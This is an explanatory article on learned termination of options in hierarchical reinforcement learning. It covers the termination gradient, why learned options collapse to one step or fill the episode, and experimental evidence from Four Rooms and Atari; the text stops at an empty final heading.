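# Learned option termination: why learned options shrink to one step or fill the episode, and whether duration caps hold

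## What is an option, and what does learning when to end one involve?

In reinforcement learning, an option is a policy for acting over a stretch of time, with a rule for when to stop. In a maze, walking to the doorway could be an option, made up of single actions such as stepping left. An agent with options decides on two levels. The upper level picks an option, and the option's policy then picks each action until the option ends. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out this framework and tried it with options they had written by hand. Later methods learn options from reward, including the stopping rule, which often drifts until options either end after a single step or run until the task is over.

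### Reinforcement learning in a small maze

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for sequential decision making, in which an agent interacts with an environment and tries to maximise its expected total reward. Four Rooms, the maze that Sutton and colleagues used, is small enough to illustrate all the basic terms. It is a grid of cells divided by walls into four rooms, with single-cell doorways between neighbouring rooms.

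The *state* is the cell the agent stands in, and the *actions* are up, down, left and right. A move goes the intended way with probability 2/3 and otherwise slips in one of the other three directions. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The *reward* is +1 at the goal and zero everywhere else. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start to the goal. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Because the next cell depends only on the current cell and the action, the maze is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical setting for these problems.

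Later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives after a delay of k steps is multiplied by γ^k, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Sutton and colleagues used γ = 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts as about 0.35 after a delay of ten steps. The *return* is the discounted sum of all rewards from some moment on, and the *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The goal cell has value 1. If moves never slipped, a cell next to the goal would have value 0.9 under the best policy, the cell behind it 0.81, and so on back through the maze.

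The values of neighbouring states hang together. If r is the reward for the next step and s′ the state it leads to, then

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. An agent that is still learning does not know V(s′), so it puts its current estimate there instead. This is *bootstrapping*: estimating the value of a state from the estimated value of the states that follow it. Sutton and colleagues showed it at work in the maze. They set every value to zero except the goal's, updated all the cells over and over, and the region of accurate values grew outwards from the goal by one cell per round. Bootstrapping spares the agent from waiting for the end of an episode before it learns anything. The price is that a wrong estimate in one cell leaks into the estimates of the cells around it.

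### The parts of an option

An option has three parts. The *initiation set* is the set of states where the option may start. The *intra-option policy* picks the actions while the option runs. The *termination function* β gives the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in a given state.

Sutton and colleagues gave their agent eight hallway options, two for each room, with one leading to each of the room's two doorways. Each option's initiation set was the room plus the other doorway. Its intra-option policy followed a shortest path to the target doorway. Its termination function β was 0 inside the room and 1 outside it, doorways included, so the option ran until the agent left the room. A single action is also an option, with β equal to 1 everywhere, so it always lasts one step.

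The definition has hardly changed since. *OneDemo* (2026) keeps all three parts, while *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) drops the initiation set, so any option can start in any state.

Something still has to choose among the options, and that is the job of the *policy over options*. The usual way to run the two levels together is *call-and-return execution*:

1. The policy over options picks an option for the current state.
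2. The option's intra-option policy picks an action. The agent takes it, collects a reward and arrives in a new state s′.
3. The option ends with probability β(s′).
4. If it does not end, the agent goes back to step 2 with the same option. If it does, the agent goes back to step 1 and chooses again.

An option also ends when the episode ends. The agent checks β only when it arrives in a new state, so every option lasts at least one step.

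Between steps 1 and 4 the agent cannot switch to another option. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) calls this the commitment problem, because an option that was a good choice when it started may become a bad one partway through, and the agent still has to finish it. Sutton and colleagues measured how much this can slow an agent down in a second navigation task, where seven options each steered the agent straight to a landmark. An agent that followed every option all the way to its landmark needed 600 steps to reach the goal. When it could drop an option as soon as switching looked better, it turned before reaching the landmarks and needed 474. The best possible path took 425.

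### Why the time between decisions varies

In an ordinary MDP, the agent makes one decision per step. Under call-and-return execution, the policy over options decides only when an option ends, and that time isn't known in advance. The same hallway option might take four steps from one cell and nine from another, or nine from the first cell if the agent slips a few times. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) describes the time between two decision points as a random variable. A decision problem with this property is called a *semi-Markov decision process* (SMDP). Sutton and colleagues proved that any MDP becomes an SMDP when the agent chooses only among a fixed set of options and runs each to its end. This is because where an option ends, how long it takes and how much reward it collects depend only on the option and the state where it began, which is all an SMDP requires.

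The value equation needs one change. If option o starts in state s and ends k steps later in s′, its value is

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k V(s′) ].

The duration k determines how many rewards the agent collects during the option and how heavily it discounts everything afterwards. Suppose a hallway option gives no reward along the way and ends at a doorway worth 0.8. At the start, the option is worth about 0.43 if it takes six steps and about 0.23 if it takes twelve.

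Options add this complication, but they can also make values spread much faster. With the goal in a doorway, Sutton and colleagues found that hallway options gave every cell in the maze an accurate value after two rounds of updates, while single actions had reached only the cells within two steps of the goal. They noted that this was a favourable case because the goal was where some of the options ended. When they moved it to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never fully solve the task, and the agent needed single actions as well.

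All of this holds for options that stay fixed. An agent that is learning β keeps changing how long its options last, which changes the SMDP in which it learns its policy over options. Klissarov and colleagues count this kind of nonstationarity among the main difficulties of learning a hierarchy.

### How long an option lasts

In the simplest case β is the same in every state. Call the expected duration L. The option always takes one step, and with probability 1 − β it then carries on as if it had just begun, so L = 1 + (1 − β)L, which gives L = 1/β. (This ignores the end of the episode, which can only make the option shorter.)

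| β | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 step |

A small change in β affects an option's average duration far more when β is near zero than when it is near one. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 adds ninety steps to the average, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 removes only one.

The average duration doesn't limit how long an option can run. With β = 0.1, about 35% of runs last longer than ten steps and about 12% longer than twenty. A *duration cap* imposes a limit by counting steps and forcing the option to end after a set number. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, termination then depends on the time elapsed as well as on the state.

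### Termination, switch and duration

In step 4 of call-and-return execution, the policy over options can pick the option that just ended, and in many states that is the sensible choice. A *termination* is the end of an option, whichever option comes next. A *re-selection* is a termination followed by the same option, and a *switch* is a termination followed by a different one. *Duration* is the number of steps from an option's start to its termination, so a re-selection starts the count again.

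Suppose an agent in Four Rooms crosses a room and reaches the east doorway on its tenth step. Here are three ways its options could have produced those ten steps, where "East" is the hallway option for that doorway and "North" is the option for the room's other doorway.

| What the options did | Terminations | Re-selections | Switches | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, with β = 0 until the doorway | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 steps |
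| East, with β = 1 everywhere, picked again every time | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 step |
| East and North in turn, with β = 1 everywhere | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 step |

(The choice that follows the tenth step falls outside the count.)

In the second row, the option terminates at every step, but the agent never switches to a different one. Its moves and reward can be identical to those in the first row. Neither the path nor the number of switches would then distinguish the two agents. The number of terminations would, but it would not distinguish the second agent from the third, which keeps switching options.

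The probability of switching options in a state s′ is the termination probability β(s′) multiplied by the probability that the policy over options then picks a different option. If β is 1 everywhere and the policy over options re-selects the current option 95% of the time, each option lasts exactly one step, but the agent switches only once every twenty steps on average. A low switch rate therefore doesn't prove that the options are long.

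### What option-critic added

The hallway options worked because Sutton and colleagues knew where the doorways were. Most later attempts to find options automatically looked first for useful subgoals and then trained a policy to reach each one, which in the worst case can take as much work as solving the whole task. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) uses no subgoals. Its method learns the intra-option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options together, from the task reward alone. The designer specifies only the number of options, and every option can start in any state.

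The method gives each intra-option policy and termination function adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them to raise the expected return. A critic estimates the values of states and options by bootstrapping. The update to the termination function β, called the *termination gradient*, makes an option more likely to end in states where the critic's estimated value of choosing an option again is higher than that of continuing the current one.

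Bacon and colleagues tested the option-critic method in Four Rooms. They put the goal in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved it to a random cell in the lower right room. On average over 350 runs, the option-critic agent recovered from the move faster than two agents that learned with single actions only. With either four or eight options, the learned terminations were more likely near the doorways, although the method had no information about where the doorways were. This is the outcome one would hope for from learned termination, and the initial weights did not favour it. The researchers computed β with a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and set all its weights to zero at the start. Every β therefore started at 0.5, so an untrained option lasts two steps on average, and any later change in that length comes from training.

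Training can also push β to either end of its range. A *one-step option* has β near 1 everywhere, so the policy over options decides at every step, as an ordinary policy would. Klissarov and colleagues describe this as a collapse to flat control. A *whole-episode option* has β near 0 everywhere, so the policy over options makes one choice at the start and a single intra-option policy does the rest. Both are valid options under the 1999 definition, but each makes one of the two levels redundant.

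Options that fill the whole episode also matter for supervision. An agent that commits to a long course of action may persist with it after circumstances have changed, and the end of an option is a natural point for a person to follow what the agent is doing and correct it. A bound on how long the agent may commit is attractive because it should ensure that such points keep occurring.

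## Why does training on return push options towards lasting one step?

To train the termination function β on the expected return, Bacon and colleagues derived how the return changes when an option becomes slightly more likely to end in a given state. This termination gradient follows in a few steps from the value of arriving in a state with an option already running.

### The termination gradient

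Suppose the agent is running option o and has just arrived in state s′. With probability 1 − β(s′) the option continues. Its policy and its β depend only on the current state, so continuing it is worth the same as starting it there, which is Q(s′, o). With probability β(s′) the option ends and the policy over options chooses again, which is worth V(s′). The value on arrival is the average of the two:

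U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) V(s′).

V(s′) is itself an average over the options that the agent might pick next:

V(s′) = Σ π(o′ | s′) Q(s′, o′),

where π(o′ | s′) is the probability that the policy over options picks o′, and the sum runs over all options. The current option is one of them. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes V as the expected value of switching to a new option, but V also covers the chance that the agent re-selects the option it was already running.

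The *option advantage* is the value of continuing minus the value of choosing afresh, A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′). *When Waiting is not an Option* uses it to write the value on arrival more compactly:

U(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − β(s′) A(s′, o).

Suppose the agent in Four Rooms is running East and reaches a cell where continuing is worth 0.60 and choosing again is worth 0.70. The advantage is −0.10. With β at 0.5, the value on arrival, U, is 0.65, and every increase of 0.1 in β adds 0.01. If the two values were swapped, each increase would subtract 0.01. For fixed Q and V, U is a straight line in β, so it is highest at one end, β = 1 if the advantage is negative and β = 0 if it is positive. If the advantage is exactly zero, every β gives the same U.

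The agent doesn't set β directly. It adjusts parameters θ, from which it computes β, and a change in θ may alter β in later states as well as in s′. The derivative of U therefore has two parts:

∂U(s′, o)/∂θ = −(∂β(s′)/∂θ) A(s′, o) + γ E[ ∂U(s″, o′)/∂θ ],

where s″ is the next state and o′ is the option that takes the agent there. This has the same shape as the equation that links the values of neighbouring states, with the first term in the place of the reward. A value is a discounted sum of rewards, so by the same reasoning the derivative is a discounted sum of these terms. Writing J for the expected return, Bacon and colleagues arrive at the *termination gradient theorem*:

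∂J/∂θ = −Σ μ(s′, o) (∂β(s′)/∂θ) A(s′, o).

The sum runs over all state-option pairs. The weight μ(s′, o) measures how often the agent arrives in s′ while running o, with later arrivals counting for less. The derivation holds the intra-option policies and the policy over options fixed.

During training the agent takes one small step on each arrival:

θ ← θ − α (∂β(s′)/∂θ) A(s′, o),

where α is the step size. If β is a sigmoid with a separate θ for every option and state, then ∂β/∂θ = β(1 − β), which is always positive. The sign of the advantage alone then decides the direction. If the current option is worth less than a fresh choice, its β rises and it will tend to end sooner in that state. If it is worth more, its β falls. The factor β(1 − β) only sets the pace. It is 0.25 when β is 0.5 and about 0.05 when β is 0.95, so β slows down as it approaches either end.

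### Return gives no reason to prefer long options

Bacon and colleagues noticed that the termination gradient tended to shrink options over time. They expected this because single actions are enough to solve any MDP. *When Waiting is not an Option* makes the same point. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) adds that options trained on return will tend to disappear in the long run.

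On its own, this argument explains why nothing lengthens an option, but not why it would shrink. If an option's policy is already optimal in every state, running it without a break and re-selecting it at every step bring the same return. The advantage is zero, so the gradient is also zero, and a termination probability β that starts at 0.5 stays there. For the option to shrink, there must be states where choosing again looks better than continuing.

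While options are still imperfect there are plenty of such states, and ending options there improves the return. Sutton and colleagues' interruption theorem proves this for any fixed policy over options with exact values. If the agent ends the current option wherever continuing is worth less than choosing afresh, it does at least as well from every state, and strictly better from any state where it might go on to interrupt an option. One example is the time their agent saved by turning before it reached a landmark. In another, the agent had to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2, using one controller that stopped at 1 and another that stopped at 2. Running the first controller to its end meant braking almost to a standstill halfway, and the trip took over 200 steps, compared with 121 with interruption.

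Long options may have advantages that the return doesn't include. *When Waiting is not an Option* argues that options mainly help agents with limited time to compute, because an agent that has chosen an option can stop deliberating until the option ends. But deliberating at every step doesn't lower the return unless the designer adds a penalty for it.

### If V is the value of the best option, β can only rise

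Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, analyse a version of option-critic in which V is the value of the best option in the state:

A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − max Q(s′, o′).

No option is worth more than the best one, so this advantage is never positive. β rises in states where another option looks better and stays the same where the current option looks best, because the advantage there is zero. If each state has its own parameter, β never falls.

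When an agent's policy over options always picks the best option, that option's advantage is zero, however far ahead of the next best option it is. If East is worth 0.9 in some cell and the next best option is worth 0.3, East's advantage is zero, just as it would be if the two were tied. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) points this out and adds a separate penalty based on the gap to the next best option, because the return itself gives a clearly superior option no push to continue.

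So β rises a little whenever another option looks better, even briefly or by mistake, and correcting the mistake later doesn't bring it back down.

### Noisy estimates make other options look better

Such mistakes are frequent. In *The Termination Critic*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) blame the collapse to single actions partly on training β with the advantage. They note that another option often has the higher value during learning, which can be "simply due to noise in value estimation".

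A small calculation with invented noise illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose all options are truly worth the same in some state, and at each update every option's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The agent picked its current option earlier, in another state, so that option is no more likely than the others to have a high estimate here, and its error averages zero. The highest of several noisy estimates, however, is too high on average, and this bias grows with the number of options. If V is the highest estimate, the current option therefore looks worse on average than a fresh choice, even though all the options are equal.

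| Number of options | Chance that another option looks better | Mean advantage of the current option | Updates for β to go from 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −0.056 | about 1,760 |
| 4 | 75% | −0.103 | about 970 |
| 8 | 87.5% | −0.142 | about 700 |

The last column assumes a sigmoid β with its own parameter θ and a step size of 0.25, the value Liu and Jing give for the original Four Rooms experiments. With two options, an update adds 0.25 × β(1 − β) × 0.056 to θ on average, and θ must rise from 0 to about 2.94. The counts are for one option in one state. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so one update can change β in many states.

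Halving the noise would halve the drift and double the number of updates. The drift is also slower when the current option is truly better than its rivals, so noise has the most effect when the options are close in value. If the current option is truly better than its only rival by 0.3, the rival looks better less than 2% of the time, the mean advantage is about −0.0009, and β takes about 115,000 updates to reach 0.95.

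Short options necessarily have similar values. If every option ends after one step, a poor choice affects only that step, because the agent can choose again immediately. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Bacon and colleagues used in Four Rooms, one step in the wrong direction reduces the value by about 2%. As β rises, then, the differences in value between options shrink, and the same amount of noise raises β faster.

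### Where the updates lead

Liu and Jing replace the gradual updates with the rule they take them to be heading for, which they call greedy interruption:

β(s, o) = 0 if Q(s, o) > V(s), and 1 otherwise.

Their Proposition 1 is about an agent that uses the same estimates to choose options and to test for termination, with V as the highest of those estimates. The current option's estimate can't exceed the highest one, so the first case never applies and β is 1 at every step. The agent therefore makes the same moves as one with β fixed at 1 and has the same *regret*, the total reward an agent misses by not making the best choice every time.

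The proof relies on how the rule treats ties. When V is the highest estimate, there is a tie every time the current option is the best, and greedy interruption ends the option in that case. Under the 1999 interruption theorem, an option ends only if continuing is worth strictly less, so it would keep running for as long as it remained the best.

With the second convention, an option could last fifty steps. But if the policy over options always picks the best option, and no two options have exactly the same value, the agent behaves the same under either convention, because the policy immediately reselects the best option whenever it ends. The value on arrival is also the same, since U doesn't depend on β at a tie. Liu and Jing's claim that the learned rule adds nothing to the return therefore holds under either convention, but the claim that the rule ends every option after one step depends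 on which convention is used.

The termination gradient follows neither convention, because it is zero at an exact tie. An option that looked best every time it reached some state would keep its initial β there, so Proposition 1 doesn't by itself show that training takes β to 1. Noise in the estimates fills most of this gap in the argument. It sometimes makes even the best option look worse than another, and the gradient then raises β and never lowers it again. The drift towards one-step options thus depends on errors in the estimates as well as on the objective, and it should slow down as the estimates settle.

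### If V is an average, β can also fall

Bacon and colleagues proved their theorem with V as the average option value under the policy over options. With that definition the advantage can be positive, and Proposition 1 no longer applies. But the critic in their algorithm bootstraps from the value of the best option, and they also treat V as that value when they discuss Atari games.

How much the definition matters depends on how the agent explores. In Four Rooms, the policy over options was ε-greedy, picking a random option with probability ε = 0.1 and the option with the highest estimate otherwise. With two options, it therefore picks the one with the higher estimate 95% of the time. If that option leads by 0.1, V is 0.005 below its value, so its advantage is +0.005 and the other option's is −0.095. Both values of β now move in a sensible direction, but the upward push on the worse option's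 β is 19 times as strong as the downward push on the better option's. With a step size of 0.25 and no noise, the worse option's β takes about 1,050 updates to rise from 0.5 to 0.95, while the better option's takes about 20,000 to fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

Without noise, such an agent would end up with the options we want, each continuing where it is best and ending where it isn't. With the same noise as before, the current option's mean advantage is −0.051 when the two options are truly equal, close to the −0.056 that the maximum gives. The mean advantage rises with the current option's true lead and turns positive at a lead of about 0.16. β drifts up at smaller leads and down at larger ones.

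When V is an average, β can therefore fall as well as rise, but it still drifts upward wherever the differences between option values are small compared with the noise in their estimates. This drift arises because the policy over options chooses by estimated value. If the policy picked entirely at random, the errors would cancel and equal options would have a mean advantage of zero. A policy that always picked the option with the highest estimate would make the average equal the maximum.

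### When continuing blocks exploration

An agent that always picks the option with the highest estimate may never find out that another one is better. One standard remedy is an *upper confidence bound* (UCB), which adds a bonus to each option's estimate. The less often the agent has tried an option, the larger its bonus. In Liu and Jing's Theorem 2, the agent adds this bonus when it chooses options but uses the raw estimates to decide whether to end the current one. V is then the raw estimate of the option that the policy over options proposes, which need not be the highest raw estimate.

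One constructed example has a single state and two options, each with two actions. Both actions of the good option give a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Both actions of the bad option always give a reward of 1/2.

1. The agent tries every action once, starting with the good option. With probability 1/16, both tries of the good option pay nothing.
2. The good option's estimate is then 0 and the bad option's is 1/2. The bad option is running.
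3. Whenever the bonus leads the policy over options to propose the good option, the termination test compares 1/2 for continuing with 0 for the proposal. The bad option continues.
4. The agent never tries the good option again, so it never corrects the estimate.

From then on the agent loses an average of 1/4 per step. This happens with probability 1/16, so its expected regret after T steps is at least (T − 2)/64, which grows linearly. If options end at every step, the proposal always goes through, and the expected regret on the same task is at most 64 ln T + ½(1 + π²/3), which grows only logarithmically. The linear lower bound doesn't exceed the logarithmic upper bound until about 44,000 steps. Before that, the theorem doesn't show which agent does worse.

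Resetting the option at the start of each episode doesn't always solve the problem. Liu and Jing give a two-step task in which the first state offers only the bad option. The agent therefore always reaches the real choice with the bad option already running, and its regret still grows linearly.

This does not contradict the interruption theorem, which assumes exact values and a fixed policy over options. Here the values are estimates, and the termination rule prevents the agent from gathering the experience that would correct them.

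Theorem 2 is a worst-case result. Liu and Jing also describe a task where blocking exploration helps. The good option always gives a reward of 1, the bad one always gives 0, and the agent happens to be running the good one after its first tries. Greedy interruption stays with the good option and loses no further reward, while an agent that ends options at every step keeps retrying the bad one.

Option-critic as people train it differs from the theorem's setting in two more ways. Its β comes from a sigmoid, which never reaches exactly 0, so a learned β can delay exploration for a long time but can't prevent it. Option-critic also used ε-greedy choice, whereas the logarithmic bound applies to UCB. With ε fixed at 0.1 and two options, an agent that ends options at every step picks the worse one at least 5% of the time, however long it trains. In the task above, this adds 0.0125 to its regret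 per step, so its regret also grows linearly.

Theorem 2 also describes the opposite of shrinkage, an option that continues when it should have ended. It supports Liu and Jing's claim that learned termination can do harm, but it doesn't explain why options become short. They conclude that a termination function trained on return cannot help. Their theorems show only that it isn't guaranteed to help, and it did help in some of their experiments.

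### What an agent gains by ending options at every step

Theorem 3 gives a guarantee for agents with β fixed at 1. Such an agent picks an option and an action afresh at every step, which amounts to picking one item from a list of option–action pairs. It is therefore equivalent to an ordinary agent without options whose "actions" are those pairs, and any regret bound for the ordinary agent carries over. Liu and Jing use a known bound for an algorithm called UCBVI-BF. Leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that matter less in long runs, the regret grows no faster than

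√(H S D T),

where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, D the number of option–action pairs in each state and T the total number of steps.

The theorem applies only if the states are few enough to list, the rewards are known and deterministic, and the episodes have a fixed length. The agent must also learn a model of how its actions change the state and compute optimistic values from it. Adding an exploration bonus at each level isn't enough. Option-critic learns by gradient steps without such a model, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

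The bound also doesn't show any benefit from having options. With eight options and four actions, D is 32. With the four actions alone, D is 4 and the bound is about 2.8 times smaller. Liu and Jing note that the larger figure is loose when several option-action pairs amount to the same action, unless the agent pools what it learns about them.

Sutton and colleagues saw a use for options even in an agent that chooses again at every step. Values can spread faster with multi-step options, as they did in Four Rooms, and the agent can then use those values to choose at each step. This works only if the options are long while the agent is computing their values, so an agent whose options have already shrunk to one step during training loses the advantage.

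## How far do learned options shrink in experiments, and does it cost the agent anything?

Few papers report how long learned options last when nothing keeps them from shrinking. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning* that researchers have corrected the termination gradient ever since the first option-critic paper, because otherwise the agent learns to terminate its options all the time. Uncorrected agents mostly appear as baselines in papers that propose a remedy.

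### How short the options become

Bacon and colleagues noticed the shrinkage but published no figure for it. They also tested option-critic on four Atari games, where they added a small termination margin that helped the agents keep their options long.

*When Waiting is not an Option* reports the most complete collapse. Its agents used a neural network to learn four Atari games over as many as 80 million frames. Without a penalty for terminating, the average termination probability quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted one step. In Amidar, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the agent without a penalty chose an option again at every step, even between intersections.

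Ammoura and colleagues found milder shrinkage in Four Rooms. They trained plain option-critic with four options for 5,000 episodes, in ten runs with different random seeds, and tested each agent on 100 episodes. The options lasted 1.46 steps on average. A typical episode took about 27 steps and included 17 terminations. The agent switched to a different option after seven of them and re-selected the option that had just ended after the other ten.

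These options may not have finished shrinking. If the agent kept a separate β for each option in each of the maze's usual 104 cells, 5,000 episodes of 27 steps would give each β about 320 updates. With the invented noise used earlier, β needed about 970 updates to rise from 0.5 to 0.95 when there were four options. Parameter sharing in the neural network may explain why the Atari agents' options shrank all the way to one step.

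### Learned options that look longer

Two results from Bacon and colleagues seem to go against this trend. The first is their maps of Four Rooms, where options were more likely to terminate near the doorways. These maps don't show how long the options lasted. If β were 0.6 inside a room and 0.9 at its doorways, the map would have the same pattern, but options would still end within two steps on average. The researchers also say that they penalised switches in some experiments, but not which ones, so the maps may come from agents trained with that penalty.

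The second result is from Pinball, a task where the agent steers a ball through a maze of obstacles. After 250 episodes with four options, Bacon and colleagues plotted the ball's path in a different colour for each option and described the options as extended in time. However, the colour stays the same when the agent picks the same option again, so an option that ends at every step can produce the same picture as one that runs without a break. *When Waiting is not an Option* draws this distinction for its own plot of Amidar, where the agent was penalised for terminating options and the long stretches of one colour were single runs.

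### Forcing every option to end after one step

Liu and Jing tested whether shrinkage matters by comparing ordinary option-critic with a version that fixed β at 1. They used Four Rooms with the goal in the east doorway and gave the agents one, two, four or eight options. Each step carried a penalty of 1, so the agent did best by taking the shortest path. They ran the comparison in five versions of the maze, one without random disturbances and four in which the agent sometimes slipped to a neighbouring cell or jumped to a random one. In each version, they trained 350 agents of each kind for 1,000 episodes and compared them in pairs with matching seeds.

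An agent's results during training depend partly on how much it is still exploring. Liu and Jing therefore froze each agent after training and calculated exactly how many steps it would need on average from a random cell, counting at most 1,000. The policy over options still made 10% of its choices at random.

| Options | Steps with learned termination | Steps with one-step options | Difference (95% interval) |
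|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | −0.7 (−2.6 to 1.2) |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | −0.9 (−7.9 to 6.2) |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | −7.2 (−21.3 to 7.0) |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | −5.1 (−12.8 to 2.6) |

An agent with a single option can only re-select it, so any difference between the two kinds of agent in the first row is due to chance. Both kinds improved about eightfold between one option and eight. Every interval contains zero, but with eight options, learned termination could still be saving as many as 13 steps, or about 10%.

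Learned termination therefore helped little in this task. The experiment is weaker evidence about long options, because the learned options were probably short as well. Liu and Jing don't report their lengths, but in their version of option-critic the termination gradient can only raise β. If β started at 0.5, as in the original experiments, each option lasted at most two steps on average. Forcing options to last one step would then have shortened them by at most one step on average. An agent whose options last ten steps might do better or worse than either kind of agent tested here.

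Liu and Jing also ran the comparison with the original reward, which comes only at the goal. This time they counted steps over the last 100 episodes of training, when the agents were still exploring. Learned termination now made a clear difference, but whether it helped or hurt depended on the number of options.

| Options | Steps with learned termination, relative to one-step options (range over five mazes) |
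|---|---|
| 2 | 11.6% to 23.8% fewer |
| 4 | from 0.9% fewer to 5.0% more |
| 8 | 11.1% to 37.0% more |

They attribute the harm with eight options to the blocked exploration in their Theorem 2, since a larger set of options gives the agent more to explore. This doesn't explain why learned termination helped with two options. The reward and the measure both differ from those in the first comparison, so it is also unclear which difference led to the effect. The effect may occur only while agents are exploring.

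The pattern did not carry over to neural networks. Again with eight options, agents with learned termination took 29% fewer steps in one of two continuous-movement versions of the maze and 16% more in the other. Each result came from 50 seeds, and both intervals included effects in the opposite direction.

### Why more options helped at all

Liu and Jing trace the eightfold improvement to a fault in the intra-option policies rather than to the length of the options. In many states, an option settles on a wrong action and stops learning, which they call *policy necrosis*.

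Each intra-option policy is a *softmax*, which keeps a preference w for every action and picks each action with probability proportional to e^(w/τ), where τ is the temperature. The original experiments set τ to 0.001, which makes tiny differences in preference decisive. Suppose an option has four equally preferred actions and tries one that the critic rates 0.008 above the option's average.

1. With a step size of 0.25, the update raises that action's preference by 0.0015 and lowers each of the others by 0.0005.
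2. The gap between them is 0.002. Dividing by τ turns it into 2.
3. The probability of the action jumps from 25% to 71%. If the critic had rated it 0.032 above average, the probability would have jumped to 99.9%.

Once an option assigns one action a probability near 1 in a state, it rarely selects any other action there. The updates for that action also shrink almost to nothing, because they are proportional to how far its probability is from 1. The critic's estimates are very inaccurate early in training, so the action that becomes dominant then is close to arbitrary.

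Four Rooms is small enough that Liu and Jing could work out which actions lie on a shortest path and check every option in every cell. They did this in the maze where the agent was most likely to jump to a random cell. A typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight, but different options were stuck in different cells.

| Options | Cells where every option is stuck | Cells where the agent prefers a stuck option to a usable one | Expected steps |
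|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

If the options had failed independently, all eight would have been stuck in only 1.5% of cells. Liu and Jing estimate that a set of options is equivalent to about half as many independent attempts. This fits their runs with the original reward, where eight options were equivalent to 4.1 independent attempts. By their formula, however, the eight options in this table are equivalent to 6.2.

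With eight options, the agent's preferred option was usable in only 53% of cells, up from 41% with one option. The random choices made by the policy over options presumably got the agent out of many of the other cells. This works best if the agent can choose again soon, so short options might even be an advantage for an agent whose preferred option is often unusable.

A more direct fix is to make the options explore. Liu and Jing took agents halfway through training with the original reward and continued training two copies of each, one of which took a random action 10% of the time. They turned off these random actions for the final test. With one option, exploration cut the expected number of steps from 307 to 55, and all 350 seeds improved. With eight options, exploration didn't help, and the exploring agents needed 60 steps compared with 56 for the others.

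When every step was penalized, an agent that had a single option and explored throughout training needed 36.5 steps, while an agent that had eight one-step options and never explored needed 122.5. The exploring agent became slower when given more options, and needed 85 steps with eight. Liu and Jing suggest this is because the same amount of training is spread over more policies, and the policy over options has to distinguish between more options.

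The same fault may explain option-critic's original success in Four Rooms. The two single-action agents that recovered more slowly when the goal moved also used a softmax with a temperature of 0.001. Option-critic may have beaten them because it had several policies that got stuck in different places. Repeating the experiment with single-action agents that explore more would test this.

Liu and Jing's paper is a preprint, and its experiments all use small navigation tasks with one fixed goal. They don't test planning or whether options help in a new task. The very low temperature also exaggerates the problem, although a single option failed at a temperature of 0.5 in one of the neural-network tasks. On Atari, Bacon and colleagues also saw intra-option policies become deterministic. Both their paper and *When Waiting is not an Option* countered this with a term that favours more random action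 choices, so stuck options may explain less of the Atari results.

### What longer options can offer

Long options can speed up planning, as the hallway options did in the original Four Rooms. Liu and Jing tested a version of option-critic that learns from one step at a time, so their experiments don't capture this advantage.

*When Waiting is not an Option* argues that long options can also reduce the computation needed for decisions. If an agent simulates the outcome of each option before choosing, it does about a tenth as much simulation when it chooses every ten steps instead of every step. The saving depends on the agent's design. In the paper's own Atari agent, one large network feeds the option values, the intra-option policies and the termination functions. The agent has to run this network at every step to get the next action and β, so longer options save almost no computation.

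The same paper argues that long options make an agent easier to follow, because the agent can describe its behavior by naming an option instead of listing every action. With one-step options, each name covers only one action.

The evidence that long options improve scores is less clear. Riemer and colleagues trained option-critic agents on seven Atari games with a large termination margin. They also changed how the policy over options learns, so that it learns most from states where the current option is likely to end. After 10 million steps the average option lasted from about 6 steps in Jamesbond to over 1,200 in Tutankham. These agents beat published scores for A3C, an algorithm that picks single actions, in five of the games. (Riemer and colleagues count six, but at that point their agent scored 16.8 in Tutankham and A3C had scored 108.3.)

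The scores may not be directly comparable, because the implementations differ. Ordinary option-critic with the same margin did worse than A3C in four of the seven games, so a margin that favours long options wasn't enough on its own. A fairer test of the effect of duration would compare the improved method with a version whose options all last one step.

In Ammoura and colleagues' comparison, the agents with the longest options did worst. Under one kind of termination penalty, their options lasted 27 steps on average and their episodes took 69 steps, while episodes with plain option-critic took 27. The researchers' own method had the shortest episodes, at 19 steps, with options that lasted three steps. Longer options therefore aren't always better, but the agents differed in more than option duration, so the long options may not have caused the longer episodes.

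### What committing to an option can lose

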